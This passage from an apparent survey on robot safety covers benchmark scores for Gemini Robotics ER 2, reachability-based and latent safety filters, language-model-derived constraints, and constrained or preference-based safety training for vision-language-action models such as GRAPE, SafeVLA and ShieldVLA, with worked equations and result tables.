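The company refers readers to a separate document, *Gemini Robotics 2: Safety Technical Report*, for the details. The announcement contains no ASIMOV-Agentic scores, as Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, points out. Utomo's post, on the website of a company that sells customer-support software, copies out the safety figures that Google DeepMind did publish:

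| Google DeepMind's own test | Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | Gemini Robotics ER 2 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following safety instructions | 47.2% | 97.9% | 95.9% | 91.4% |
| Detecting people within 1 metre | 51.1% | 93.0% | 77.1% | 83.4% |

ER 2 improved greatly on ER 1.6, which was released only in April 2026. ER 1.6's poor results on safety instructions are surprising, because Google DeepMind's robotics team had shown seven months earlier that 200 training examples could make a planner much better at obeying physical limits. Either ER 1.6 did not get that training or the new test measures something different. Two general-purpose models nearly matched ER 2 on safety instructions, so specialised robot training matters more for judging where people are.

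Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 stopped a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and let it resume once the area was clear. However, Utomo notes that the streaming version of the model accepts only one image per second. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers more than the tested distance of 1 metre between images, so someone could already be next to a robot that relied on the planner alone by the time the next image arrived.

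### Layers, and injuries in use

Google DeepMind's safety framework combines semantic, physical and operational layers rather than relying on the planner alone. It compares them to slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident gets through only if the holes line up. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card* recommends the same division for an earlier VLA, with a reasoning model to interpret the situation and hardware-specific controllers to avoid collisions and limit force. If two layers each miss 10% of dangers, together they miss 1% when their failures are independent, but they could still miss 10% if both are models from the same family that overlook the same dangers. The physical layer is valuable partly because it fails for different reasons than the models do.

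Google DeepMind is also cautious about what its models can guarantee. It describes the feature that stops a robot when people come close as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids customers to use the model where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage, which, read strictly, would rule out most homes with a stove.

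Jindal and colleagues hope that work like theirs will help AI systems meet standards such as IEC 61508 and ISO 13849-1, which set reliability levels for safety functions. Those standards measure reliability in dangerous failures per hour of operation. A benchmark score can't be converted into that rate without data on how many hours robots have worked, how often people came close and what happened when they did. A planner that detects people 93% of the time might injure nobody for years if another sensor stops the arm, but without that sensor it might injure someone in its first week. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* notes that the release included neither independent test results nor deployment counts.

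Collecting such evidence takes a long time. To show with 95% confidence that a robot injures someone less than once in 100,000 hours, a company would need about 300,000 hours of use without an injury. One hundred robots working eight hours a day would take just over a year.

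## 2025 and 2026: safety filters that work on learned representations

Most benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 tested whether a model can detect danger. A robot also has to find a safe action while one still exists, a problem control theorists have studied for decades. In *Human-AI Safety* (2024), Bajcsy and Fisac, who both run robotics labs, proposed combining methods from control theory with those of AI safety research.

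### The argument for joining the two fields

Developers mostly make AI systems safer by fine-tuning them to produce outputs that agree with human examples or feedback. Bajcsy and Fisac object that nobody can judge an output in isolation, because the harm depends on what the person does next. In one example, a child whose parents are out asks a chatbot how to make popcorn. The chatbot tells the child to pour the kernels into a bowl and put it in the microwave. Each reply looks harmless, but the child may have picked a metal bowl. A chatbot that looked ahead would have specified a microwave-safe bowl at the start.

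Control theory can identify which present actions lead to unavoidable failures later, but it depends on hand-built descriptions of the world and crude models of people. Generative AI has general representations and predicts human behaviour better, but it lacks a mature method for analysing how an exchange with a person will develop. AI safety researchers build monitors that detect unsafe inputs, and Bajcsy and Fisac want systems that detect a danger to also compute how to avoid it.

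The paper also distinguishes values, which a system should satisfy as well as it can, from needs, such as not being electrocuted, which it must never violate. If a developer combines both in one reward, as in RLHF, a large enough gain on one can make up for a loss on the other. A hard constraint doesn't allow this trade. The paper names four sources for these constraints: explicit rules (with Constitutional AI as an early example), common sense extracted from a model, direct feedback (for example, from a user with an allergy), and inference from a person's behaviour.

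Bajcsy and Fisac's proposed filter has a fallback policy designed only to avoid failure, a monitor that checks whether the fallback would still work after a proposed action, and a rule for replacing actions that fail the check. The monitor's check allows for the worst thing the person might plausibly do. They prove that the system avoids failure whatever the main model proposes, as long as the monitor is accurate, the starting point is safe, and the person behaves within the assumed range.

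The theorem defines failure in terms of the AI's internal representation of the situation. If that representation omits the fact that a bowl is metal, the theorem can hold even when microwaving the bowl starts a fire. The paper reports no test of a working filter, only a few prompts in which GPT-4 recognised hazards such as a metal bowl in a microwave. Bajcsy and Fisac expected only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future.

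### Computing the point of no return

The monitor comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. For every state, the method computes whether some sequence of actions can still avoid failure. In one line,

V(*s*) = min { ℓ(*s*), max over actions *a* of V(*f*(*s*, *a*)) }

Here *s* is the current state, *f*(*s*, *a*) is the state that follows action *a*, and ℓ(*s*) is the distance from failure, which is negative once failure has happened. V(*s*) is the smallest distance from failure the system will reach if it takes the best possible actions from now on. If V is negative, failure is unavoidable.

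A car travelling at 30 metres per second, with brakes that can slow it by 6 metres per second squared, needs 30² / (2 × 6) = 75 metres to stop. If stationary traffic is 100 metres ahead, V is 25, the distance that would remain if the car braked immediately. If the traffic is 60 metres ahead, ℓ is still 60 because the car has not hit anything yet, but V is −15 and the car will crash even if it brakes immediately.

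A filter checks the car's proposed action ten times a second and allows it if V would still be positive afterwards. If the planner keeps the car at a constant speed from 100 metres away, the filter brakes after 0.8 seconds. If the planner accelerates by 3 metres per second squared, the filter brakes after 0.5 seconds, because the gap shrinks faster and the stopping distance grows. Control theorists call this design least restrictive because the filter doesn't change the planner's actions before it brakes.

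The car is an easy case because two numbers describe it, *f* comes from physics, and failure means a gap of zero. The traditional method calculates V at every point on a grid. With 100 values per variable, the car needs 10,000 points, and an arm with seven joint angles needs 100 trillion. Learned approximations have made larger systems manageable, but for a robot that lifts an open bag of sweets, an engineer would still have to describe how the bag folds, where each sweet is and how it slides.

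### Learning the state, the physics and the failures

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, replaced the hand-written parts with learned ones.

They first train a world model, a network that predicts the result of an action. One part compresses camera images and the robot's readings of its own position into a list of numbers called the latent state. Another predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. People then label recorded images as safe or failed, and a small classifier learns a score, positive for safe states and negative for failed ones, that replaces ℓ.

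Finally, reinforcement learning approximately solves the equation above, with latent states in place of *s* and the world model's predictions in place of *f*. The training takes place inside the world model, so it requires no further accidents with the real robot. It produces an estimate of V and a fallback policy that chooses the action estimated to be safest.

The team first tested the method on a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle, a problem with a known exact solution. The world model learned from 2,000 random drives. The filter used images and the car's heading, and it misjudged 2.4% of states, compared with 1.9% for a learned filter that received the car's true position. It wrongly classified a state as safe in 0.3% of cases, compared with 1.1% for the other filter, so its errors tended to be cautious. From 250 starting points where a crash was avoidable, its fallback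 policy avoided one 240 times, compared with 246 for the other filter.

In the second test, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch, push and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over, so a rule against contact would not have worked. In one recorded run, V was already negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, and they had fallen by step 28.

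The robot's original policy was trained with a penalty for toppling blocks. The team compared it with their filter and with SQRL, an existing method that overrides actions whose estimated risk of breaking a constraint exceeds a chosen threshold. Each row covers 50 attempts.

| Method | Lifted the block safely | Knocked over a red block | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 64% | 36% | 0% |
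| SQRL, risk threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The latent filter had 10 accidents and the stricter SQRL had 11, which is no real difference in safety. The latent filter's advantage was that the robot still did its task. But even with the latent filter, a block fell in one of every five attempts, which is a high rate for a safety filter.

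### A bag of Skittles

In the physical test, a Franka Research 3 arm handled an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The team trained the world model on 1,300 recorded movements, of which 1,000 were random, 150 were successful lifts and 150 were lifts that spilled sweets on the table. They labelled the spills by hand.

When a person steering the arm gripped the closed end of the bag and pulled up sharply, the filter took over and kept the Skittles in. When the person moved the bag from side to side by the same end, the filter only slowed the movement. It did not intervene when the person lifted the bag by its open end.

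The team also deliberately trained a bad policy on 100 demonstrations of lifting the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed inside so that nothing fell out. With an unsealed bag, this policy spilled in 11 of 15 lifts, often losing most of the contents. With the filter, it spilled in four, and three of those spills were a single Skittle. A well-taught policy dropped one Skittle in 15 lifts both with and without the filter, so the filter didn't interfere with it.

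To test the filter in unfamiliar conditions, the team replayed a movement known to cause a spill. The filter prevented the spill with green and purple Skittles bags and with a black cloth on the table, but failed with classic and peanut M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the image encoder encoded the M&M's bags as similar to Skittles bags, while the part that predicts movement had learned only how a Skittles bag behaves.

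### The lost guarantees

Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation lacks the formal assurance of classical reachability, because the world model, the classifier and the estimate of V can each be wrong. Training also discounts the future slightly so that it converges, so V would be an approximation even without those errors. Even a perfect solution would assure safety only relative to the training data.

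The filter cannot prevent an outcome that the world model cannot predict, so the data must include some unsafe behaviour. This is acceptable in an experiment with sweets, but nobody can collect 150 recordings of a robot scalding a child. For the worst injuries, developers would need simulations or staged accidents.

Several later papers each address one weakness. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a filter that also overrides the robot when the world model's uncertainty about its prediction passes a threshold. This might have helped with the M&M's, but it would also mean more interruptions in any new kitchen. In *When World Models Lie* (2026), the filter compares past predictions with what the robot then observed, builds a set of plausible states from the errors, and acts on the lowest V in the set. It does this with a version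 of conformal prediction, the statistical method behind KnowNo, that adjusts as conditions change. Because the filter adjusts only after it observes errors, it could still miss the first surprise.

The original filter also needs a new V for every new constraint. In *AnySafe* (2025), a user can set the constraint while the robot is running by providing an image of what to avoid, and the filter treats sufficiently similar latent states as failures. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) replaces the abrupt switch to the fallback policy with smoother corrections.

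Dangers are harder to filter out when the latent state lacks the information needed to detect them. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) points out that all these filters assume the latent state contains whatever makes a situation dangerous. For example, an opaque mug may look the same full or empty. If both produce the same latent state, the filter must either risk a spill or treat every empty mug as full.

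*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) proposes a way to measure this excess caution. It compares three approaches: training a classifier on top of a finished world model, including the safety labels in the world model's own training, and adding a separate encoder that learns only from the labels. The last two can in principle preserve a detail that matters only for safety, such as the faint steam above a full mug, though no encoder can recover a detail that the sensors never recorded.

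### Rules from a language model, enforced by a conventional filter

Angela Schoellig's group at the Technical University of Munich kept the conventional filter and used a language model to supply its constraints. In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the system builds a labelled 3D map of the scene from 50 to 200 images with depth readings. It then prompts GPT-4o several times for each object and takes a majority vote on which, if any, of 12 spatial relations would be unsafe. When a Franka arm is carrying a cup of water near a laptop, for example, the unsafe relation is "above". The system also asks GPT-4o whether the arm should take extra care near the object and whether it may rotate what it is holding.

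A program fits a smooth shape around the laptop and extends it upwards beyond the arm's reach. A control barrier function like the one CORE later used for driving keeps the arm out of this shape, with *h* measured outwards from its surface:

rate of change of *h* ≥ −*h*²

The filter updates the joint speeds 45 times a second, choosing the ones closest to the command that satisfy all the limits. The arm is allowed to pass over the laptop if it is holding a dry sponge. In one demonstration of extra caution, the limit became −¼*h*², a quarter of the approach rate previously allowed.

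The team steered the arm through five movements for each combination of object and scene. The table shows selected results, with the average share of time the arm broke at least one limit.

| Object held, and scene | No filter | Filter for collisions and joint limits | Semantic filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry sponge, books | 11.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Cup of water, books | 70.4% | 65.0% | 0% |
| Lit candle, laptop and books | 65.2% | 51.3% | 0% |
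| Knife, balloons and paper towel | 49.1% | 30.9% | 0% |

These zeros show only that the filter enforced the constraints it received. The team separately tested whether GPT-4o listed the right constraints, using more than 50 that people had written down. When a single prompt asked for every constraint, GPT-4o found 78% of them, and only 29% of its answers were correct. Asking separate questions raised these figures to 99% and 60%, so two in five of its restrictions were still unnecessary. The team also adjusted the prompt until it did well enough on this dataset, so results in an unfamiliar home could be worse.

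The guarantee is incomplete even when the list is right. Brunke and colleagues made the rule about tilting a penalty because a hard limit could leave the filter with no solution. The filter therefore doesn't guarantee that the cup stays upright, although the arm rotated much less with the cup than with the sponge. The scenes were also static, apart from what the robot moved. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists up-to-date estimates of the robot's state, feasible corrections and a fallback for failed optimization among the requirements of any safety filter. A person reaching across the table would make the first two much harder to meet.

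The filter also worked with learned policies on five tasks in a real kitchen, where it stopped the arm from putting a metal cup in a microwave or a pressurised spray can on a stove. In a small user study, people steering the arm completed 132 bottle-moving tasks an hour with the filter and 120 without it.

The two approaches suit different hazards. A person can read a constraint such as "cup of water, laptop, above" and delete it if it is wrong, and the filter will enforce it if the map is accurate. However, the constraint has to fit one of a few forms, such as a region around an object. Whether a bag of Skittles spills depends on where the gripper holds it and how fast it moves, which a latent filter can learn from examples. But people can't read the rule it learns, and it needs separate examples for each kind of failure. Either filter leaves the robot's main model unchanged, unlike safety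 training such as ShieldVLA.

### The loan to language-model agents

Bajcsy and Fisac's groups have since built a filter of this kind for AI agents. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) point out that refusing is sometimes dangerous, as when an agent steering a car stops responding just before an obstacle. They trained a small language model, ReGuard, with a version of the reachability equation, using text descriptions as states and words as actions. ReGuard estimates whether the agent could still avoid failure after a proposed action, and substitutes another action if not. When it did all the steering in a driving simulation, it reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs, against 39.5% for GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting. A guard that could only stop the car had the fewest crashes but got no more cars to the goal than no guard did. In a shopping test with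 a $50 budget, ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight carts, the same as GPT-4o without this training. Its main fault was overconfidence, as it approved 44% of the actions from which its own recovery then failed. It also needs a simulator that reports outcomes reliably, which many agent tasks lack.

Alignment researchers do not appear to have taken part in this work. All six members of the ReGuard team are in robotics or electrical engineering at Carnegie Mellon and Princeton, although they presented ReGuard at an AI safety conference. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) applies the same mathematics to a language model's internal states, and Bansal is a control researcher who co-wrote a 2017 overview of reachability. Roboticists have therefore applied the method to language models, but it will not be a method the two fields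 share until alignment researchers also use it.

Alignment research also contributed less to the transfer into robotics than PAISI's list of successes suggests. World models come from general machine learning research, and Nakamura and colleagues used them because they predict physical events well. PAISI calls such adaptations of classic robot safety "initial". Its white paper still shows contact between the two fields, since it thanks both Claire Tomlin, who helped develop reachability analysis, and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI for their comments.

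## 2025 and 2026: safety training for vision-language-action models

Safety training changes the weights of a robot's main model to make dangerous movements less likely, whereas a safety filter leaves the weights unchanged, so the model can keep proposing them. Behaviour cloning has no term that penalises harm, so researchers have added one with two techniques from chatbot training: learning from comparisons, and maximising reward while keeping measured harm below a limit.

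### Comparing a robot's own attempts

In *GRAPE*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained the open-source model OpenVLA on comparisons between its own attempts at tasks. The robot attempted each task many times. A program scored the attempts and paired each of the best few with each of the worst few. The team trained the model on these pairs, then repeated the cycle with the updated model.

The loss for one pair is

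*L* = −log σ( β [ log(π_θ(*w*) / π_ref(*w*)) − log(π_θ(*l*) / π_ref(*l*)) ] )

Here *w* is the better attempt and *l* the worse one. π_θ is the probability of a whole attempt under the model being trained, π_ref is its probability under the starting model, and β is a constant. The function σ turns a difference into a probability, as in reward learning from comparisons. At the start π_θ equals π_ref, so σ is 50% and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 1 and training multiplies the probability of the better attempt by 2.7 and divides that of the worse one by 2.7. The bracket is then about 2, σ is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13.

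Alignment researchers use direct preference optimization (DPO) to train language models on comparisons between responses, without a separate reward model. GRAPE changed DPO to compare whole attempts at a task instead of single steps. Across 30 tasks on a physical robot, this version succeeded in 50.3% of trials, compared with 39.3% for step-by-step DPO and 32.3% for OpenVLA trained only by imitation.

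A program scores the robot's attempts, so no person has to compare them. A vision-language model splits the task into stages, such as grasping a box and carrying it to a pot, and a vision model marks key points in the scene. A language model then writes a cost function for each stage, which might penalize passing too close to an obstacle. The program calculates e^(−cost) for each stage and multiplies the results. An attempt with stage costs of 0.2 and 0.5 scores 0.50, and one with costs of 0.2 and 2 scores 0.11. The program then weights this score and adds a bonus if the attempt succeeded, plus a term for the probability that the model being trained already assigned to the attempt.

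### What GRAPE's preferences express

The team can change the behavior GRAPE trains for by adjusting the thresholds in its cost functions. They trained one version to avoid collisions, one to use fewer steps and one to complete tasks.

| Model | Collision rate, real robot | Collision rate, simulation | Success, real robot | Success, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, imitation only | 53.3% | 66.5% | 34.6% | 27.5% |
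| GRAPE for safety | 29.8% | 46.0% | 54.3% | 37.0% |
| GRAPE for efficiency | 58.5% | 57.5% | 51.7% | 38.5% |
| GRAPE for task completion | 38.6% | 59.5% | 58.5% | 42.5% |

GRAPE trains a robot towards whatever goal the developer gives the language model that writes the cost functions. Safety is one option, but the version trained for efficiency collided more often on the real robot than the original model did. Part of the safety gain comes from the robot getting better at its task, since training for task completion alone cut the real robot's collision rate by 15 percentage points, compared with 23 for the safety version.

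A collision here means the robot hitting an object, so the results don't cover injuries to people. The reward term for the model's own probability has nothing to do with anyone's values, since it rewards the robot for doing what it would probably have done anyway. It does help with the task, though, as removing it lowered average success in one simulator from 43.1% to 38.6%.

GRAPE's loss counts as a shared method because roboticists ran, measured and adapted it. But "preference" no longer means what it did in the Berkeley driving experiments, where the program learned what a particular passenger wanted. In GRAPE, a person's wishes affect training only through the developer's choice of goal.

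### Reward under a limit

A ranking identifies the better of two attempts but sets no limit on the damage. A robot could break one glass in its best attempts and three in its worst, and GRAPE would reinforce the first kind. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a different team based mainly at Peking University, set a limit. Their problem is to

maximise *J*_r(θ) subject to *J*_c(θ) ≤ *b*

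where θ stands for the model's weights, *J*_r is the expected reward for completing the task, *J*_c is the expected cost of safety violations, and *b* is the limit. To solve it, they combine reward and cost into one expression, called the Lagrangian:

*J*_r(θ) − λ (*J*_c(θ) − *b*)

The multiplier λ is the price of a violation. Training alternates between two steps. The first adjusts θ to increase the expression at the current price. The second adjusts the price:

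new λ = old λ + α (*J*_c − *b*)

with λ never falling below zero. The price rises while the robot breaks the limit and falls when it stays under the limit. The team started λ at 0.001 and set the step size α to 0.035. For the navigation task, the limit was about 2.3 violations per episode. With those settings and invented costs, λ would develop like this:

| Round | Violations per episode | Change in λ | New λ |
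|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | +0.339 | 0.340 |
| 2 | 8 | +0.199 | 0.539 |
| 3 | 4 | +0.059 | 0.597 |
| 4 | 2 | −0.011 | 0.586 |

Suppose success earns a reward of 1, and a shortcut past a shelf of vases raises the chance of success by 0.2 but causes one more violation on average. At the starting penalty of 0.001 per violation, the shortcut has a net value of 0.2 − 0.001 = 0.199, so training encourages it. After the first round, the penalty is 0.34 and the net value is 0.2 − 0.34 = −0.14, so training discourages it.

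With a fixed penalty, an engineer would have to guess the right size in advance. SafeVLA tested several fixed penalties, and none that stayed within the limit on unsafe behavior matched the success rate of the adjustable one.

The formula allows a separate limit and penalty weight for each kind of hazard, but the training procedure the team describes counts all hazards toward one total with one limit. Touching a hot stove counts the same as bumping into a wall, so the model can make up for more stove contacts with fewer wall collisions.

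### Five hazards in simulated houses

The team trained and tested the robot in AI2-THOR, a home simulator, using 150,000 generated houses and a library of 800,000 objects. The robot had to find an object, pick one up, or do both. The team started with SPOC, a model trained by imitation in simulation. SPOC takes camera images and an instruction and chooses among 20 actions, such as moving 20 centimetres. This makes it a VLA, but far smaller than RT-2, with only three layers in each of its two main networks.

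A program in the simulator charges the robot for five kinds of violation:

- Corner: the robot collides with something in a confined space.
- Blind spot: it hits an object that it saw earlier but can no longer see.
- Fragile collection: it disturbs other objects in a crowded group while handling one of them.
- Critical point: it knocks over something in an unstable position. To find such objects, the program gives each object a tiny push and records which ones move.
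- Dangerous equipment: it touches something on a list of hazardous objects, which includes gas and a handsaw.

The project page for *SafeVLA* shows how robots behaved without safety training. One robot hit a pitchfork and dragged it along with the tines pointing forwards. Another knocked a mailbox off a rack and kept pushing it around a narrow space.

None of the five hazards involves a person, although the team names harm to humans among the risks of VLAs. The cost counts each step of a violation, so pushing against a door for ten steps counts as ten violations. Much of the measured cost therefore comes from the robot getting stuck.

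### SafeVLA's results

The main comparison is with FLaRe, which trains the same starting model by reinforcement learning for task success alone. A variant of FLaRe subtracts a fixed penalty for violations from the reward. Each cell gives the share of tasks completed and the average cost per episode in houses not used in training.

| Method | Find an object | Pick up an object | Find and pick up |
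|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only (SPOC) | 43.0%, cost 13.5 | 86.0%, cost 10.3 | 14.0%, cost 14.0 |
| FLaRe | 82.2%, cost 12.4 | 91.2%, cost 7.1 | 60.5%, cost 43.4 |
| FLaRe with fixed penalty | 75.0%, cost 4.8 | 91.8%, cost 7.5 | 45.0%, cost 18.2 |
| SafeVLA | 86.5%, cost 1.9 | 92.8%, cost 0.4 | 63.7%, cost 8.1 |

The team reports an 83.58% reduction in safety cost compared with FLaRe, summed across the three tasks, while success rose by about three percentage points on average. Cost fell sharply on every task, but the FLaRe robot hit things constantly, and on the hardest task the safety-trained robot still had about eight violations per episode. The team set each limit at 20% of FLaRe's cost, so "safe" here means at most a fifth of the cost of a model that was not trained for safety.

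The results varied by hazard. Corner violations fell from 7.79 per episode with FLaRe to 0.54, and blind-spot violations fell from 3.73 to 1.09, but contact with dangerous equipment rose from 0.020 to 0.065. Such contact is rare and the increase could be chance, but it is also the hazard a homeowner would worry about most. The single limit created little pressure in training to reduce it, since it made up a tiny part of the total.

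The method worked much less well when the robot didn't meet hazards in training. When the team trained it in simple one-room scenes without the hazardous arrangements, the safety cost on the object-finding task was 5.0 instead of 1.9, slightly worse than FLaRe with a fixed penalty.

The trained model also failed more safely. On tasks designed to be impossible, FLaRe's average cost was 71.7 and SafeVLA's was 2.2. When the team replaced words in the instructions with synonyms, FLaRe's cost more than tripled, to 41.5, while SafeVLA's rose from 1.9 to 2.5.

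Two of the team's broader claims have weaker support. They report that safety is "largely decoupled" from task success because the correlation between the two was not significant at the 1% level, but the p-value was 0.014, which is significant at the more usual 5% level. SafeVLA also did much better than FLaRe on five kinds of violation that GPT-4 had identified and that were not used in training. However, the original five definitions already covered at least 95% of these violations, so they were mostly the same events under other names.

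The team ran the trained policy on a physical two-armed robot for a picking task. They report that it avoided obstacles as it had in simulation, and they published videos but no success or violation rates. Other models first converted the camera images into estimated object positions, so the demonstration doesn't show that a policy trained on simulated images can work on real ones.

### From constrained reinforcement learning to Safe RLHF and back to robots

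SafeVLA's method for updating the model and the penalty weight λ draws on Safe RLHF, a 2023 method for language models. Josef Dai, Jiaming Ji and Yaodong Yang of Peking University worked on both. In Safe RLHF, raters judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, whereas ordinary RLHF combines them in one preference. One model learns a reward from the helpfulness judgments, and another learns a cost from the harm judgments. The language model then trains to maximize the reward while keeping the cost under a limit, with an adjustable λ that sets how heavily the cost counts against the reward.

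In an early version of the SafeVLA paper, Zhang and colleagues describe this as a way to prioritize safety constraints without tuning weights by hand. Their one major change for robots was to replace Safe RLHF's cost, a model's estimate of human judgment, with a program's count of events in a simulator. People's values therefore enter through the researchers' choice of the five hazards, and nobody outside the team judged whether these were the right ones.

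The underlying mathematics predates both groups' work. Eitan Altman's book on constrained Markov decision processes, the formal framework for such problems, dates from 1999. In 2019, three researchers at OpenAI, including Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, published a benchmark for constrained reinforcement learning. Roboticists could have taken the method directly from that literature. The Peking University group instead adapted it from language-model work because its members had already used it there.

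Constrained training is one of the better-supported shared methods. Researchers used it to train language models, some of the same people adapted it to a robot model, and both versions have measured results. There is no sign so far that language-model developers have adopted anything from the robot version.

### ShieldVLA: an objection to averages

A limit on the average number of safety violations per episode allows rare disasters. If a robot has no violations in 99 episodes and 200 in the hundredth, its average is 2, which is within SafeVLA's limit for navigation. Tayal and Nambi (2026) make this objection in *ShieldVLA* and add that the penalty weight λ, because it applies everywhere, can also make the robot overly cautious where there is nothing to hit.

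Tayal, of the Indian Institute of Science, and Nambi, of Microsoft Research, replace the single price with a safety critic. This is a network that estimates, for each image and action, the reachability value used in Carnegie Mellon's safety filters, which is negative when failure is unavoidable. It learns from the robot's own experience, and its training target is

(1 − γ) ℓ + γ min { ℓ, *Q*(next step) }

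where ℓ is the present safety margin, positive when the robot is safe, *Q* is the critic's estimate for the next step and γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.9, a present margin of 0.5 and a next-step estimate of −0.3, the target is 0.05 − 0.27 = −0.22.

ShieldVLA trains the VLA on task reward alone where the critic's estimate is above a threshold, and only to reach a safer situation where the estimate is below it. ShieldVLA needs the critic only during training, whereas a filter would use one while the robot works.

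In a test on a simulated wheeled robot, Tayal and Nambi kept the same critic but used it as a penalty everywhere. The share of episodes in which the robot reached its goal without a violation fell from 54% to 33%, and the average cost rose from 6.9 to 7.8. Separating the two kinds of training therefore mainly helped the robot complete tasks. Their method still relies partly on averages, because a budget for average cost determines how strongly the safety training is applied.

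### Safety scores from a vision-language model

SafeVLA's simulator could detect every violation, but a camera image has no label for how close the robot is to one. Tayal and Nambi obtained the margin ℓ from Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model. For the wheeled robot, the model scores each image from 0 to 1 on five questions. The program then computes a weighted sum of the scores, with weights of 5 for closeness to an obstacle, 4 for heading towards it, 5 for contact, 2 for how much of the obstacle is hidden and 3 for lack of room to manoeuvre. For example, scores of 0.8, 1, 0, 0.5 and 0.6 would give 4 + 4 + 0 + 1 + 1.8 = 10.8 out of a maximum of 19. A simple statistical model, fitted to labels that record only whether anything unsafe happened in each episode, converts this total into a positive or negative margin.

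The practice of having one model grade another against written criteria comes from language-model training. Tayal and Nambi write that they "transplant this paradigm to safety supervision", and they cite Constitutional AI among its sources. AutoRT used written criteria to choose tasks, while Tayal and Nambi use them to train the model that moves the robot.

However, the scores are weak just before contact, when they matter most. On images from that stage, the best version ranked an unsafe image as more dangerous than a safe one only 61% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. That version included two extra questions, which a larger model had written after seeing earlier mistakes. A smaller scoring model did worse on those images, yet the robot trained with it performed almost as well, with 56% safe successes and a cost of 7.6, compared with 54% and 6.9. Accurate judgment close to an obstacle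 therefore can't explain much of ShieldVLA's advantage.

Replacing the scores with a plain signal for collisions led to fewer violations but many fewer completed tasks on the wheeled robot and on a simulated arm. When the household robot had to fetch objects, the change led to more violations and more completed tasks.

### What ShieldVLA adds to SafeVLA

Tayal and Nambi compared the two methods on five benchmarks, with 200 test episodes each. They counted an episode as a success only if the robot reached the goal without any violations, a stricter measure than the one in SafeVLA's own tests.

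| Simulated task | SafeVLA: safe success, cost | ShieldVLA: safe success, cost |
|---|---|---|
| Car seen from above | 22%, 2.66 | 32%, 1.30 |
| Wheeled robot | 34%, 14.6 | 54%, 6.90 |
| Household robot, finding | 59%, 1.82 | 68%, 1.44 |
| Household robot, fetching | 34%, 8.98 | 49%, 5.50 |
| Arm reaching past a cylinder | 34%, 13.4 | 45%, 3.50 |

The ShieldVLA paper reports an average gain of 0.13 in success rate and 57% lower safety cost. The success figure matches the paper's results, but the cost figure is a little high, since the five reductions average about 47% and the summed cost falls by 55%. ShieldVLA's cost advantage is smallest when the household robot has to find an object. There the advantage was 0.38, while ShieldVLA's own cost varied by 0.23 between training runs. The researchers ran ShieldVLA three times on each benchmark but give only one figure for SafeVLA.

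Even the better method left the robot failing or breaking a rule in 32% to 68% of episodes. Although Tayal and Nambi object to limits on average cost, they report average cost themselves, so their results don't show how bad ShieldVLA's worst episodes were. SafeVLA found that its worst navigation episodes had far lower costs than FLaRe's.

All five benchmarks are simulations. Two of them used larger models than SafeVLA did, with OmniVLA controlling the wheeled robot and a version of OpenVLA controlling the arm. This is some evidence that this kind of training works on models closer to those that companies build. Using the method on a physical robot would require recalibrating the scores and setting a new threshold for the critic, and Tayal and Nambi leave both to future work. Like the learned safety filters, the critic needs training data that includes near misses.

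Other researchers have tried different ways to calculate the safety cost. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses a video world model to predict the cost of a VLA's future actions and trains the VLA with a limit on that cost. *SafeStage* (2026) describes a benchmark called OopsieVerse that measures mechanical, heat and fluid damage to objects on a continuous scale. Costs based on such a scale could distinguish a scratched table from a smashed window, which SafeVLA's all-or-nothing costs can't do.

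### How common safety training is

Safety training is rare among VLAs. In their 2026 survey, Li and colleagues put constrained training in one of seven categories of training-time defence and list safety-aware training among the open problems. They don't count how many models use it, so any estimate has to rest on indirect evidence. *VLSA* (2025) states that most existing VLAs overlook safety. In 2026, Tayal and Nambi had only one published safety training method to compare with, because older constrained reinforcement learning methods had no published versions for VLAs. This evidence suggests that a handful of research projects have used safety training, compared with a much larger number of VLAs trained to imitate demonstrations.

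*Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation* (2026) puts different kinds of obstacle in the same position and measures whether a robot moves more cautiously around those that call for it. Current policies built on VLMs and VLAs did not do so consistently.

Companies have taken part in some of this research. The SafeVLA team used robotic hands from PsiBot, which has a joint laboratory with Peking University, and Microsoft employs one of ShieldVLA's two authors. These connections are not evidence that any company sells a robot trained this way. Google DeepMind has described safety training for its planner, but it recommends separate safeguards for the VLA that moves the robot.

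Companies have practical reasons for this choice. SafeVLA trained for 15 to 25 million steps per task, with at most 600 steps per episode. On the navigation task, violations per episode usually took about a million steps to fall below the limit of 2.3, so the robot must have had close to 4,000 violations, or more, before meeting the limit. A simulated robot can do that without harming anyone, but a company that trains mainly on demonstrations from real robots would first have to build a simulator containing the hazards it wants the model to avoid. *VLSA* also raises the objection that training enforces no boundary while the robot runs, and a company that needs an external guard anyway may see less reason to pay for safety training.

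## 2025 and 2026: reading and steering the inside of robot models

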